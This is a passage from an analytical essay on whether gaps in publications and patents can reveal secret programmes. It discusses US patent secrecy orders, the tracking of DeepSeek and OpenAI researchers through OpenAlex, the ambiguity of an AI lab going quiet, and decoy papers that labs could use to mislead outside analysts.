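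Flerov also had the advantage of watching a single subject that he already knew could be dangerous. Suppose an analyst monitors 1,000 topics, one of which has a secret programme, and each of the others has a 1% chance of going quiet for some ordinary reason. On average, the analyst will find about ten silences with ordinary causes and 0.9 caused by secrecy, so only 8% of the silences will point to a secret programme. A 1% false-alarm rate was low enough to make silence nearly conclusive in the table, but it is far too high for a search across the whole literature.

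### Secret patents

Governments can also create gaps in the patent record. On 1 July 1940, within weeks of Breit's appeal to the journals, the US Congress allowed the patent office to order that inventions stay secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended this power to peacetime.

Under the patent secrecy system described by Nestor (2026) in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, patent office staff compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects and refer possible matches to a government agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order. While the order is in force, the inventor may not tell anyone about the invention, and the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. In peacetime, orders need renewing every year.

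At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and the Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356. None of the new orders applied to a private inventor. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a less authoritative source, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025, which is consistent with adding its count of 102 new orders to the federation's total and subtracting its count of 30 removals.

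An analyst can see from these totals that secrecy has increased, but not which technologies it covers. The current list of sensitive subjects is classified, and Nestor reports that the most recent list available in readable form dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. Individual secret applications are also hard to find, because an outsider cannot distinguish a secret application from no application at all.

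In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the wartime secrecy orders after the patents had become public. The patent office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Gross excluded the atomic bomb patents, most of which stayed secret after the war, and compared the other secret patents with later inventions and publications.

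Secrecy did keep technology out of view. New terms in the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or the wider literature until the war ended. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for topics that have disappeared from publications, since a topic kept secret from the start leaves no visible gap. Flerov could notice that papers on fission were missing only because physicists had already published on the subject for more than a year.

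Gross also found that companies with many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, with effects that lasted until at least 1960. An analyst might have noticed that such a company was patenting less in one field, but would not have known whether it was working there in secret or had given up. Long secrecy also reduced later inventors' use of the patents. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 had 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which had typically stayed secret for longer.

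### Following AI researchers

An analyst could look for similar gaps in AI by tracking named researchers, the topics each lab publishes on, and staff moves between labs. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the names of 223 authors from five DeepSeek papers and used publication records in OpenAlex to trace the careers of 211 of them.

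Zegart and Johnston mainly asked where China's AI researchers had trained. Of the 201 authors with known employers or universities, 111 had records only at Chinese institutions and 49 had spent some time at American ones. They did not look for people who had stopped publishing, so they did not test whether such a stop gives a warning.

An analyst could use DeepSeek's author lists to decide whom to follow. The four people named as core contributors to a DeepSeek programming model in June 2024 were also core contributors to its R1 reasoning model seven months later. In June 2026, an update from the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers with 356 authors, 31 of whom had contributed to every paper. If several of these regular authors were missing from DeepSeek's next paper, their absence would be more informative than that of people who had contributed only once.

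For most individuals, a gap in publication means little. If a researcher's papers appear at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−r). Zegart and Johnston also examined the 265 authors listed on OpenAI's o1 safety report, whose median output was 16 publications. If all 265 had averaged two papers a year, each would have had a 14% chance of publishing nothing in a given year, and about 36 of them would have done so by chance.

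Silence from a whole team looks much less likely to be luck. If ten such researchers published independently, the chance that all ten would publish nothing in a year is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. But colleagues at a company do not publish independently, because a single new rule can stop them all. The calculation rules out luck but does not help an analyst tell whether the cause was a dangerous discovery or a change of policy.

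The records also contain mistakes. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reports that OpenAlex seems to have combined one author's record with that of a biomedical researcher. Similar errors may affect the DeepSeek study, which lists Boston Children's Hospital and a drug company among its authors' current employers. If OpenAlex merges an AI researcher's record with that of a namesake who still publishes, the researcher will seem active after they have stopped publishing. If it splits one person's papers between two records, the older record will make it seem that they stopped publishing when they didn't.

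Staff moves are hard to follow for a similar reason. A researcher's new employer appears in OpenAlex only when a new paper lists it, so someone who joins a secretive lab and stops publishing may still appear to work at a university. An analyst would need other evidence, such as company websites or professional profiles. Author lists can also change when nobody has moved. DeepSeek's first paper listed 53 people in business, data annotation and other support roles as contributors but not as authors, and 40 of them were listed as authors on later papers.

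### What an AI lab's silence could mean

For AI companies, *b* is much higher than it was for university physicists. Frontier labs keep much of their training research private to protect their products, and they can pay researchers enough to make up for not publishing. If there is a 50% chance that a lab will stop publishing on a topic for commercial reasons, silence raises the estimated chance of a dangerous programme only from 10% to 17% in the example above. A short gap is even weaker evidence at a lab such as Google DeepMind, which reportedly delays some papers by six months.

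Silence across a whole company also does not indicate which capability is coming. Suppose an analyst thinks a lab is twice as likely to be close to an advance in autonomous hacking as to one in biological design. If the lab would stop publishing in either case, the odds are still two to one after it goes silent. Flerov could infer the subject of the American programme because the gap in publications was in nuclear physics.

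A gap in one topic would be more useful, particularly if the lab continued to publish on equally profitable topics. Staff moves could add to the evidence. If several virologists joined a lab that had never employed any and then stopped publishing, an analyst would have a reason to ask whether the lab was working on biology. This would not work for every capability. AI's progress in hacking came largely from better general-purpose models, so a lab could make a model much better at hacking without a separate hacking project whose papers could disappear.

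### Decoys

A lab that knows analysts are watching its publications can also mislead them. It could save finished papers on minor results and release them at its usual rate while keeping its main project secret. If it did this well, the chance of silence during a secret programme might fall from 90% to 10%, the same as if there were no programme, and the journals would provide no evidence either way.

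Decoy papers could leave an analyst worse off than someone who had never checked. In the example with *a* at 90% and *b* at 10%, continued publication lowers the chance of a secret programme from 10% to about 1%. If the papers are decoys, the chance is still 10%, but an analyst who does not suspect them will believe it is about 1%. Breit's committee let some harmless papers through, but evidently too few to hide the gap from Flerov. AI tools that write papers would now make such a gap much easier to fill.

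A lab or government could also make rivals spend money on a threat that does not exist, just by telling its researchers to stop publishing on a topic. Analysts can make both tricks harder by comparing publications with evidence that is more difficult to fake, such as new laboratories, equipment purchases and the movement of senior staff.

The possibility of deception can make people ignore a true warning. Lavrenty Beria, the head of Soviet intelligence, suspected that the reports on the atomic bomb were a Western trick to waste Soviet resources. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," he told an intelligence adviser, according to The Independent. The British report had been in Moscow for almost a year when Stalin ordered a study of the bomb.
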